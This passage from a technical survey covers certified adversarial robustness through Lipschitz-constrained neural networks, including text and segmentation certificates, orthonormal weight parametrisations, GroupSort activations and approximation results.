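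The problem extends beyond handwritten digits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three people and GPT-4 classified adversarial CIFAR-10 images. The study used their answers to judge 727 of 2,629 images invalid, because the attack had hidden the original object or added a different one. The people's average accuracy was about 90%, close to the ceiling that the study predicted for ever larger networks. With so few participants the exact figure is uncertain, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target when the perturbation budget allows such changes. Before choosing a radius, a designer can search within it for images that people would label differently.

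### Edits to text

Pixel distances do not suit text, because an attacker can change the length of the input by inserting or deleting characters. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives certificates for the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another.

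Their classifier, LipsLev, converts each character into a vector, combines neighbouring vectors within a sliding window (a convolution), and adds up the results over all positions. Inside the network the data are lists of vectors, so the number of edits is no longer a usable distance. The researchers instead use the ERP distance, which is the smallest total obtainable by matching up two lists. Each matched pair adds the length of the difference between its two vectors, and each unmatched vector adds its own length.

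One edit can then move the list of character vectors by at most the greatest length of any character vector or of the difference between any two. The convolution has one weight matrix for each position in the window, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of the matrices' norms, because each character passes through every position as the window slides. Dividing each layer's output by its Lipschitz constant limits the change in the gap between any two scores to 1 per edit. The certified radius is therefore the gap rounded down, so a gap of 2.4 certifies two edits.

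On the news dataset AG-News, the best version of LipsLev had an ordinary accuracy of 74.8% and a certified accuracy of 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. Certification took about 0.01 seconds per text. Trying every possible single edit took about 29 seconds per text, with up to 85,686 variants to check, and gave a true robust accuracy of 62.1%. The bound therefore failed to certify more than a third of the robust texts. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, an older method based on intervals certified up to 33.9% for one edit, while LipsLev certified at most 18.7%. But the interval method took about three seconds per sentence and could not handle two edits.

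The constraint also made the classifier much less accurate. In a separate comparison on SST-2, unconstrained networks reached 86% to 89% ordinary accuracy, while constrained ones reached 63% to 67%. Always guessing the same class would score 55.7%. Soft constraints did not help, because weak penalties left almost nothing certified and strong ones produced networks that gave nearly the same answer to every input.

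Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested networks with only one convolutional layer. Their method does not extend to transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, because transformers usually group characters into tokens, which the method cannot handle, and because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Excessive invariance is a risk here too, since changing one character can turn "now" into "not".

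### Labels for every pixel

In image segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, for example to mark roads and pedestrians. Requiring every label to stay fixed would usually give a tiny certified radius, because a few pixels near the edges of objects nearly always have small margins. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) instead limit how many labels can change.

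The method first computes a certified radius r for each pixel from that pixel's margin. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of length ε can change the vector of all pixels' scores by at most Lε. Changing one pixel's label requires a change of at least Lr in that pixel's scores. The squared lengths of these changes add across pixels, so an attacker can change a set of labels only if the sum of their r² is at most ε². To find the worst case, a program sorts the pixels by increasing radius and counts how many it can include before the sum exceeds ε².

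Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.20, and ε is 0.12. Three of the radii are below 0.12, so checking the pixels separately would allow three labels to change. But the squares of the two smallest radii add up to 0.0100. Adding the third square would bring the total to 0.0200, above the limit of ε² = 0.0144, so at most two labels can change.

On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the method guaranteed that 81.8% of pixels would keep their correct labels at a radius of 0.1, taking about 0.1 seconds per image. Randomized smoothing on an unconstrained network reached 83.1% but took about 62 seconds per image. Its score came from only 100 images, while the Lipschitz result covered the whole test set.

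The radius of 0.1 is very small for images of this size. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has over three million values, and a perturbation of this radius can change only 650 of them by one brightness step. Even so, the guarantee was weak for small objects. For the "person" class, Massena and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true areas as a share of the area covered by either. It was 47.4% without an attack, but the guaranteed minimum at radius 0.1 was only 3.8%. The true worst case may be much better, because the calculation includes every combination of score changes within the limit, and no change to the image could produce many of these.

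## Why orthonormal weights, and which activations suit them

After choosing a norm and a radius, the designer has to constrain the layers. In the Euclidean norm, the simplest rule is to keep every weight matrix's spectral norm at or below 1. The resulting certificates are valid, but their radii are often much smaller than they need to be. Orthonormal matrices remove much of this shortfall, provided that the activations between them do not reintroduce it.

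### What a limit on the norm leaves out

A layer that multiplies its input by diag(2, 0.5) doubles one coordinate and halves the other. If the next layer multiplies by diag(0.5, 2), it undoes both changes. Together the layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of their spectral norms is 4. Dividing each matrix by 2 satisfies the norm limit but shrinks the margins by the same factor as the bound, so the certified radius is still a quarter of what the true Lipschitz constant would justify.

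Square orthonormal matrices V and W avoid this slack because their product is also orthonormal: (VW)ᵀVW = WᵀVᵀVW = WᵀW = I. Changes of width can still cause slack. For example, the column (1, 0)ᵀ maps x to (x, 0), and the row (0, 1) then maps (x, 0) to 0. Both matrices are orthonormal, so the bound is 1, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

*L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (Qian and Wegman, 2018) explains that a network limits the certified radii when it shrinks the distance between inputs. If it correctly classifies two inputs from different classes, their margins can add up to at most √2 times the distance between their score vectors. Each certified radius is the margin divided by √2, so if the inputs are 2 apart and the layers shrink this distance to 0.5, the two radii add up to at most 0.5. They could have added up to 2 if the network had preserved the distance.

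A classifier does not need to preserve every distance between inputs, because inputs of the same class can safely move closer together. Qian and Wegman therefore limit the norm of each matrix without making it orthonormal, so that training can shrink some distances and keep others. The risk is that training also shrinks directions that the network needs.

This risk grows with depth because training sends a gradient backwards through every layer to work out how each weight should change. Each layer multiplies the gradient g by Jᵀ, where J is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of its local slopes. If the layer is 1-Lipschitz, then ‖Jᵀg‖ ≤ ‖g‖, so the gradient can shrink but cannot grow. If the gradient lies along a direction with a singular value of 0.8 in each of 20 layers, it shrinks to about 1% of its original length. Li, Haque and colleagues call this gradient norm attenuation in *Preventing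 Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*. It also leaves the trained network with much smaller slopes than the constraint allows.

A layer is gradient norm preserving if ‖Jᵀg‖ = ‖g‖ for every g. A weight matrix meets this condition exactly when its rows are orthonormal. Layers with this property can be stacked to any depth without weakening the gradient.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, found that dividing a matrix by its spectral norm rarely leaves all its singular values at 1, although in principle it could. They compared this method with one that pushes every singular value towards 1, training 1-Lipschitz networks to separate real images from generated ones as steeply as possible. With the same architecture and activation, near-orthonormal weights raised the score from 1.36 to 2.16 on MNIST and from 1.62 to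 2.08 on CIFAR-10.

They also proved that requiring orthonormal weights does not rule out any of the steepest functions a norm-bounded network with a single output can compute. If the network's weight matrices all have spectral norms of at most 1 and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace every weight matrix with an orthonormal one without changing the function. The theorem does not cover functions that are flatter in places.

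### How ReLU wastes the bound

ReLU never increases a distance, but it often destroys one. For example, it turns both −1 and −3 into 0.

The product of a ReLU network's layer norms can overestimate its Lipschitz constant. For example, the absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and a small ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer multiplies x by the column (1, −1)ᵀ, and the last layer adds the two ReLU outputs using the row (1, 1). Each matrix has spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2, twice the true constant. Dividing both matrices by √2 brings the bound down to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2.

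Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved that no ReLU network of this plain layered kind can avoid the problem in the maximum norm. For a function of one variable, they add the total change in slope along the line to the sizes of the slopes at the two far ends. This quantity is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|, whose slope changes from −1 to 1, and 2 for a straight line of slope 1. Applying ReLU cannot increase it, and a weighted sum can increase it only in proportion to the sizes of the weights. A network with a layer product of k can therefore reach at most 2k, so |x| needs a layer product of at least 2, however deep the network is.

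Oscillating functions are worse. The slope of sin x never exceeds 1, but each full period adds 4 to the total. By the same calculation, ten periods require a layer product of at least 21.

Huster and colleagues extended this limit to the Euclidean norm, but their argument assumes that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its maximum-norm constant. This is false for the column (1, 1)ᵀ, whose spectral norm is √2 but whose maximum-norm constant is 1.

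Anil and colleagues proved a theorem for the Euclidean norm about networks with a single output, weight matrices with spectral norms of at most 1, and activations that act on each neuron separately, never decrease and never have a slope above 1. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all qualify, after scaling if necessary. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. For the gradient to have this length, no layer may shorten it during backpropagation, so every neuron that affects the output must have an activation slope of 1. For ReLU, this means that the neuron's input is positive. A ReLU that receives only positive inputs returns them unchanged, so the layers combine into a single linear one.

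This theorem rules out computing |x| exactly, but adding layers may still bring the network closer to it, and in experiments extra depth helped a little.

The same tension appears in trained classifiers. Anil and colleagues trained MNIST networks with orthonormal weights and an overall Lipschitz bound of 10. The steepest slopes they observed in the ReLU networks were closer to 8, while networks with a sorting activation came much nearer to the limit. In unconstrained ReLU networks, almost no neuron was active on more than 40% of the training images. Under the tightest constraint, about 10% of the neurons were active on every image and so acted as linear units.

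Huster and colleagues measured the effect on certificates by training ReLU networks with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST while penalising the layer product. Strengthening the penalty at first enlarged the certified radii, but it reduced ordinary accuracy and eventually stopped helping. Adding layers gave only a mild improvement in the Euclidean norm. The certificates were about as weak on the training images as on new ones, which suggests the networks could not fit the data well enough under the penalty.

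Much larger radii were possible on these datasets. For 95% of MNIST images, the nearest image of a different class was at least 4.06 away in Euclidean distance, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 4.58. Some function can therefore certify those images at half these distances, about 2.0 and 2.3. Huster and colleagues construct such a function but acknowledge that it would probably do badly on new images.

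They also showed that a tighter bound can solve ReLU's problem in simple cases. For the network that computes |x|, we can bound both layers together by checking every on–off pattern of the two neurons, which shows that no slope is steeper than 1. Such bounds take more computation, and they too become very loose for functions that oscillate. The alternative is to keep the layer product and change the activation.

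### Activations that preserve the gradient

Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two and the larger value first, it turns (−1, 3, 2, 0.5) into (3, −1, 2, 0.5). This version is called MaxMin, or MinMax in some papers, and an earlier paper introduced it as the "orthogonal permutation linear unit". Sorting the whole layer at once is called FullSort.

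Because GroupSort only rearranges values, it acts as a permutation matrix around any input without ties. Permutation matrices are square and orthonormal, so the gradient keeps its length. The activation is still nonlinear because different inputs need different rearrangements. It can also map different inputs to the same output, as any useful classifier must. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become (1, 0).

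A network with MaxMin activations can compute |x| with a tight Lipschitz bound. The first layer multiplies x by (1, −1)ᵀ/√2, MaxMin sorts the pair in descending order, and the last layer multiplies by (1, −1)/√2. For x = −3, the pair is about (−2.12, 2.12). Sorting gives (2.12, −2.12), and the last layer returns 3. Both matrices have spectral norm 1, so the product of the layer norms equals the true Lipschitz constant of |x|, which is 1.

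The absolute value can also serve as the activation. Its slope is 1 or −1 except at zero, so it also preserves the gradient's size. It folds the space along an axis, and an orthonormal matrix placed before it can turn the space so that the fold falls anywhere. Under the spectral norm limit, networks with MaxMin and networks with the absolute value can compute the same functions. The example above shows how MaxMin can reproduce the absolute value. The reverse follows from the identity max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2, with a minus sign before the second term for the minimum.

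Neither activation contradicts the theorem about linear networks. The absolute value decreases on negative inputs, and MaxMin does not act on each neuron separately.

Qian and Wegman tried a smaller change, a two-sided ReLU that outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). It is 1-Lipschitz and gives different outputs for −1 and −3, which ordinary ReLU maps to 0. But adding the two outputs to get |x| takes a weight row of norm √2. In the simplest construction, scaling that row to meet the norm limit gives |x|/√2, which is better than |x|/2 but less than the full slope.

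Anil and colleagues compared activations by training 1-Lipschitz networks to approximate high-dimensional cones with slope 1. They chose the task so that a perfect fit would score 1. The table gives the results for two input sizes and two depths.

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
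| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Approximating a cone favours activations that preserve the gradient, because the cone has slope 1 almost everywhere. A classifier's scores need not have this slope, but MaxMin networks also had higher ordinary accuracy and larger margins than ReLU networks on MNIST, with weights constrained in the maximum norm.

FullSort did best on the cones, but Anil and colleagues report that it is often harder to train than MaxMin. The two can compute the same functions if the network has enough layers. A stack of MaxMin layers can sort a whole list by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and FullSort can reproduce MaxMin if large biases keep each pair's values in a separate range. Custom code can also run MaxMin as fast as ReLU.

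### Which functions the networks can approximate

A network must preserve gradients to compute steep functions, but preserving them does not guarantee that it can compute every function the bound permits. Anil and colleagues gave the first general proof that a network can approximate such functions. For any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any positive tolerance, some 1-Lipschitz GroupSort network with groups of two stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere on the set.

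The proof rests on a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximating functions. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others if it meets two conditions:

- For any two inputs and any two target values no further apart than the inputs, some member of the family takes those values at those inputs.
- For any two members f and g, the family also contains max(f, g) and min(f, g).

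A single linear layer satisfies the first condition. Placing the networks for f and g side by side gives a network that outputs the pair (f, g), and adding a final MaxMin to produce their maximum and minimum satisfies the second.

The theorem limits the size of each row in the weight matrices rather than requiring orthonormal weights. When the input distance is Euclidean, each row of the first matrix has length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix sum to at most 1. These limits still hold when the proof places two networks side by side, but a spectral norm limit may not. For example, stacking two copies of the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with spectral norm √2, although each row has norm 1. Anil and colleagues therefore left open whether GroupSort networks with spectral norm limits can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. In experiments, they had found no such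 function that these networks failed to approximate. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still noted that the result does not immediately transfer to the Euclidean setting used for most certificates.

The restriction to a single output also matters because a classifier produces one score for each class. Anil and colleagues extend their result to several outputs only in the maximum norm, and Brau and colleagues describe the general case as unknown. A designer can instead approximate each score with a separate 1-Lipschitz network. The gap between two such scores can then shrink by up to 2 times the size of the perturbation, instead of √2 times, so the certified radius is the margin divided by 2.

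An approximation theorem of this kind does not give the network size required. González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026), in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, relate size to error for smooth functions and weights constrained in the maximum norm. If a function has q inputs and smoothness α, roughly the number of derivatives it has, a network with S parameters can reach an error proportional to S^(−α/q). When α is at least 1, the network's Lipschitz bound stays fixed as the network grows. They also show that this rate is close to the best possible when α is above 1.

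For ten inputs and α = 2, halving the error takes about 2⁵, or 32, times as many parameters. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor would be 2¹⁵³⁶, far beyond any computer. These figures are for the hardest functions of a given smoothness. The function that separates cats from dogs may be much easier to approximate, but the theorems do not show that it is.

Networks with ReLU can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function if they have a different structure. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their own input. This makes sorting possible with ReLU, because

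max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x) and min(x, y) = y − ReLU(y − x).

A residual layer can therefore implement MaxMin. A separate proof for layers of this form shows that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The usual rule of adding the two branches' constants gives a looser bound of 3, with 1 from the identity and 2 from the correction, because it ignores that the correction opposes differences in the input.

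Murari and colleagues proved two versions of the result, both for a single output. The first allows unlimited width and depth and requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz, but it does not separately limit the first linear map. In practice, people normally limit that map to norm 1, and the theorem does not cover this case. The second version explicitly limits every layer and needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs, but it uses a new architecture with extra linear maps between the residual layers. The paper has no experiments, so it is unclear how well that architecture trains. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) extends the approach to a modified transformer.

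ReLU is therefore a poor choice for a plain stack of norm-limited layers, but it can work well inside a suitable residual layer.

### Whether the constraint prevents accurate classification

Huster and colleagues concluded that the limits on what these networks can represent might hurt their performance on harder problems. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, reply that this confuses a network's scores with its decisions. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot match a target such as 5x, which is too steep, but a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score. Any ordinary network has some Lipschitz constant L, and dividing all its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same predictions.

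The reply holds even for norm-limited ReLU networks. Since ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for any positive c, dividing each matrix by its spectral norm and rescaling the biases to match leaves every prediction unchanged. However, this also divides the margins by the product of those norms, so the certified radii are no larger than before.

Béthune and colleagues also prove a stronger result, using the same score as Leino and colleagues, the signed distance to the boundary. For any two-class classifier with a well-behaved boundary, this score keeps the same decisions, has slope 1 almost everywhere and gives every input the largest radius those decisions allow. If the two classes are separated by some positive distance, some 1-Lipschitz GroupSort network classifies them without error. The boundary can be as intricate as the data require, because the constraint limits only how steeply the score changes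 across it. To demonstrate this, they trained such a network to reproduce the distance to a nearly fractal, snowflake-shaped boundary.

These are statements about which networks exist, and training might not find them. The most direct evidence that it can do so comes from Béthune and colleagues, who used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They replaced the labels with random ones, so that a network could only memorise them. Their 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% accuracy on these training images, which shows that it had plenty of capacity and that training could use it.

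A network that can memorise random labels may still be inaccurate on new images. On CIFAR-10, a small 1-Lipschitz network without residual connections or other common aids reached 88.2% accuracy on test images. Qian and Wegman's ordinary network reached 95.0% on the same dataset, and their norm-limited one 79.2%. The three networks differed in architecture and training, so these results do not isolate the effect of the constraint, but they suggest that it still reduces accuracy somewhat in practice, even though the theory does not require this.

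Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, and in particular to its temperature, a scale factor usually left at its default value. An ordinary network can compensate for a bad temperature by enlarging its weights, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot. Changing the temperature let them trade ordinary accuracy for larger certified radii, or the reverse. The 88.2% is ordinary accuracy, obtained with settings chosen to favour it, and not certified accuracy.

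## Keeping a weight matrix orthonormal during training

A designer can easily start with an orthonormal matrix, but ordinary training does not keep it orthonormal. Suppose one column is (1, 0) and a training step adds a vector of length 0.1 at a right angle to it. The column becomes (1, 0.1), which has length about 1.005. After 100 such steps, each at a right angle to the current column, the length is √2, and the layer can stretch distances by at least that factor.

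Brau and colleagues group the methods by where the constraint acts. A soft constraint uses a penalty to pull the weights back towards orthonormality after each step. A hard constraint uses either a formula that turns unconstrained parameters into bounded weights or an optimiser that keeps the matrix orthonormal at every step. The formulas below are for dense layers, which multiply by a full matrix, and convolutions need extra work.

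### Pulling the weights back with a penalty

Parseval networks add a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. Minimising the penalty fully after every training step would take too long, and it could move the weights far from where the training step put them. Cisse and colleagues therefore take a single small step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The effect is easiest to see in the singular values. Any matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. Then WWᵀW = UΣ³Vᵀ, so the update keeps U and V and changes each singular value s to

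(1 + β)s − βs³.

A singular value of 1 does not change, smaller positive ones grow, and moderately larger ones shrink. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98 over three steps. But Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 for their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and at that β the first step raises 0.5 by only about 0.0001. When a singular value is close to 1, each step removes 0.06% of its remaining distance from 1, so halving that distance takes about 1,150 steps.

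Meanwhile, the training gradient keeps pushing the weights away from orthonormality. If it raises a singular value by 0.00003 per step, the value settles at about 1.05, where the correction cancels the increase. Over twenty layers, this shrinks every certified radius by the factor of 2.65 calculated earlier.

The evidence on how far the weights drift from orthonormality in practice is mixed. In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, Cisse and colleagues found singular values tightly concentrated around 1, while ordinary training spread them widely. This was so even though each update corrected only a random 30% of the rows, which reduces the computation needed for the correction to about 9%. Anil and colleagues, however, found in their MNIST experiments that Parseval weights could be far from orthonormal when the gradients were large compared with the correction, a particular risk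 when training stops early. The balance between the gradient updates and the correction may explain both results. As the learning rate falls towards the end of training, the updates shrink and the correction can bring the weights closer to orthonormal.

A penalty takes little computation, works with any architecture and lets the weights depart from orthonormality where this helps the task.

### Turning free parameters into bounded weights

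To enforce a hard constraint by construction, the layer multiplies its input by W = Φ(θ), where θ is an unconstrained matrix that the optimiser adjusts and Φ is a formula whose output always satisfies the bound. Training computes gradients through Φ, so any standard optimiser works. Computing W once after training and storing it makes predictions as fast as in an ordinary network.

The table lists the main formulas, and its last column gives the main extra work in each training step. A is the matrix θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A).

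| Method | Weights W | Singular values | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ/‖θ‖ | At most 1 | A few matrix–vector products |
| Almost-orthogonal rescaling (AOL) | θ with rescaled columns | At most 1 | One matrix product |
| Björck iteration | Repeat W ← W(3I − WᵀW)/2 | Approach 1 | Two matrix products per repeat |
| Polar factor | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) | All 1 | An inverse square root |
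| Cholesky | θ(Lᵀ)⁻¹, where θᵀθ = LLᵀ | All 1 | A factorisation and a triangular solve |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | All 1 | A matrix inverse |
| Exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | All 1 | Several matrix products |
| Block reflector (BRO) | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | All 1 | The inverse of a smaller matrix |

Multiplying a vector by an n × n matrix takes about n² multiplications, while the other operations take a multiple of n³. In a layer 1,000 units wide, one Björck iteration takes eight times as many multiplications as applying the layer to a batch of 250 inputs.

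#### Limiting the norm

Let θ be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), whose singular values are 1.62 and 0.62. Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value, the spectral norm, which leaves singular values of 1 and 0.38. Power iteration estimates the spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by θ and θᵀ until it lines up with the direction that θ stretches most. This takes little computation because the vector from one training step is a good starting point for the next. But stopping early underestimates the norm, so a robustness certificate that relies on the estimate can be invalid.

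Shrinking the small singular values hurt performance in the cone-fitting task that Anil and colleagues also used to compare activations. Björck weights fitted the cones better than spectrally normalised weights and took fewer training steps, and the gap widened as the number of dimensions grew.

Capping only the singular values above the limit shrinks the matrix less. In the example, it would reduce 1.62 to 1 and leave 0.62 unchanged. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares seven ways of constraining weights in a small CIFAR-10 network trained with Muon, an optimiser that makes each update roughly orthonormal. Only spectral normalisation and two capping methods came within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay. One of the others, "spectral hammer", let the norm exceed its target during training, so it was not a hard constraint in that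 test.

AOL, which Prach and Lampert introduced in 2022, divides each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of θᵀθ. In the example, θᵀθ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), which sum to 2 and 3, so AOL divides the first column by √2 and the second by √3. The resulting singular values are 1 and 0.41.

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, give one condition that proves the bound for AOL, spectral normalisation and orthonormal weights alike. Suppose that a diagonal matrix T with positive entries satisfies

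‖θx‖² ≤ xᵀTx for every vector x.

Dividing each column of θ by the square root of the matching entry of T then gives a matrix with a spectral norm of at most 1. Substituting x = T^(−1/2)z shows this, because the left side becomes the squared length of the new layer's output for the input z, and the right side becomes ‖z‖².

Spectral normalisation sets every diagonal entry of T to ‖θ‖². AOL sets each diagonal entry to the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of θᵀθ. This choice satisfies the condition because ‖θx‖² is the sum of the terms (θᵀθ)ᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, and 2|xᵢxⱼ| is at most xᵢ² + xⱼ². Orthonormal weights satisfy the condition with T = I.

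If the columns of θ are perpendicular, each row sum is the squared length of a column, and AOL makes the matrix exactly orthonormal. Araujo and colleagues prove that AOL comes closer to orthonormality than any other column scaling that passes the same row-sum test, which helps explain why AOL layers end up almost orthonormal after training. But the row-sum test is stricter than the condition itself, so a scaling that meets the condition but fails the test might come closer.

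#### Making a given matrix orthonormal

Replacing every singular value of θ with 1 gives the polar factor, UVᵀ. It is the orthonormal matrix closest to θ, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. For the example matrix, the polar factor is a rotation by about 27 degrees.

Björck iteration reaches the same matrix using only multiplications. Each step is the Parseval update with β = 0.5. However, Anil and colleagues run the iteration inside the layer, so the network makes its predictions with the corrected weights and training takes the correction into account.

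The iteration can diverge if the starting matrix has large singular values. For example, a singular value of 3 would become −9 and then 351. Scaling θ so that its spectral norm is at most 1 prevents this without changing the final result. Every positive singular value then rises towards 1 without passing it. In exact arithmetic, the norm limit therefore still holds if the iteration stops early, although the bound may be less tight.

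Small singular values approach 1 slowly, because each iteration multiplies them by at most 1.5. A value of 0.01 takes about ten iterations to reach 0.5 and a few more to come close to 1, while a value of exactly 0 stays at 0. Dividing the matrix by its spectral norm before the first iteration helps, because dividing by a looser upper bound makes all the singular values smaller than necessary.

Each repeat took Anil and colleagues about 0.02 seconds for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. To save time, they used two or three repeats per step during training and 15 or more at the end, and this did not hurt their classifiers.

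Other ways of computing the polar factor can be less reliable. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, tested LOT, which uses Newton's method to find the inverse square root. LOT lost orthogonality when some singular values of the parameters were much smaller than others, even in 64-bit arithmetic. Starting from a standard random initialisation instead of the identity matrix was enough to cause this.

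The Cholesky method computes W without iteration. It factors θᵀθ into LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal, and sets W = θ(Lᵀ)⁻¹. Then WᵀW = L⁻¹θᵀθ(Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I. This gives the same matrix as the Gram–Schmidt process, which keeps the direction of the first column and makes each later column perpendicular to those before it. For the example matrix, the result is the identity, whereas in the polar factor both columns change direction.

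Implementations usually add a small positive number ε to the diagonal of θᵀθ, because the factorisation fails if a singular value of θ is zero. This changes each singular value of W from 1 to s/√(s² + ε), where s is the matching singular value of θ. The result is slightly below 1, so the bound still holds.

#### Building rotations and reflections

The Cayley transform and the exponential use θ only to describe a rotation, so the resulting matrix need not be close to θ. For a 2 by 2 example of the Cayley transform, let A have rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). Then I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), and (I + A)⁻¹ is the same matrix divided by 1.25. Their product has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees.

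The general proof takes one line. Transposing A changes its sign, and I − A and I + A can be multiplied in either order, so

WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I.

The inverse always exists for a skew-symmetric A, but the transform cannot produce every orthonormal matrix. In two dimensions, it cannot produce reflections, and a half turn would need infinitely large parameters.

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A is orthonormal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. In two dimensions, exp(A) rotates vectors by an angle in radians equal to A's single parameter. It can produce a half turn but not a reflection. Computing exp(A) means cutting off an infinite series, which can break the Lipschitz bound. With a parameter of 0.5, stopping at A²/2 gives a matrix that lengthens every vector by 0.8%, and twenty such layers would stretch distances by up to 17%. Using more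 terms or a smaller A reduces the error.

BRO, from the paper by Lai and colleagues, produces reflections. Its parameter V is a tall matrix, and P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects any vector onto the space that V's columns span. Projecting twice changes nothing more, so P² = P. Since W = I − 2P is symmetric,

WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I.

The layer reverses every vector in the column space of V and leaves vectors perpendicular to that space unchanged. For the single column V = (1, 2)ᵀ, its weight matrix has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6).

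If V has n columns, the matrix to invert is only n by n, which saves computation, and the formula needs no iteration. But V must have fewer columns than rows, because if V is square and invertible, W is always −I and training cannot change it. A single BRO layer also cannot represent most rotations, because its matrix is always symmetric. Lai and colleagues found that deep networks of BRO layers still performed about as well as those built from more general orthonormal layers.

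### Letting the optimiser keep the weights orthonormal

All of these formulas add computation to every forward and backward pass. Hu and colleagues avoid this in LipNeXt by treating the orthonormal matrix X itself as the parameter. The network multiplies by X as usual, and only the update rule changes.

Let G be the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to X. The matrix XᵀG has a symmetric part, which would change the lengths of the columns or the angles between them, and a skew-symmetric part, which would only rotate them. The optimiser keeps the skew-symmetric part,

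A = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2,

and updates X ← X exp(−ηA), where η is the learning rate. Since exp(−ηA) is orthonormal, so is the new X. In the example at the start, the column would move from (1, 0) to (cos 0.1, sin 0.1) and keep its length of 1.

Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would be slow. But large networks train with small learning rates, around 0.001, so the exponent is usually small and a few terms of its series are enough. LipNeXt chooses the number of terms from the size of the exponent, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

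| Size of the exponent | Series stops at |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | The second power |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | The third power |
| 0.25 to 1 | The fourth power |
| 1 or more | Full exponential |

This adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update. Within these limits, stopping at the third or fourth power shortens vectors very slightly. Stopping at the second power lengthens them, but by a factor of at most about 1 + 2 × 10⁻⁷. After 1,000 such steps, the spectral norm could exceed 1 by at most 0.0002, apart from rounding errors.

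To stop these errors from building up, LipNeXt replaces X with its polar factor at the end of every epoch, a full pass through the training data. It computes the polar factor from a singular value decomposition, which finds U, Σ and V directly. This is slow for a large matrix but practical once per epoch.

LipNeXt also uses Lookahead, which steadies training by regularly averaging the current weights with those from several steps earlier. Averaging two orthonormal matrices usually breaks orthonormality. For example, the average of the identity and a quarter turn shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt instead returns to the earlier matrix, adds up the exponents of all the steps since then, and applies half of the total as a single rotation.

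Removing either the reset or Lookahead lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point at the smallest radius tested. Those figures do not measure how far the weights drifted from orthonormality, so they do not justify skipping the reset.

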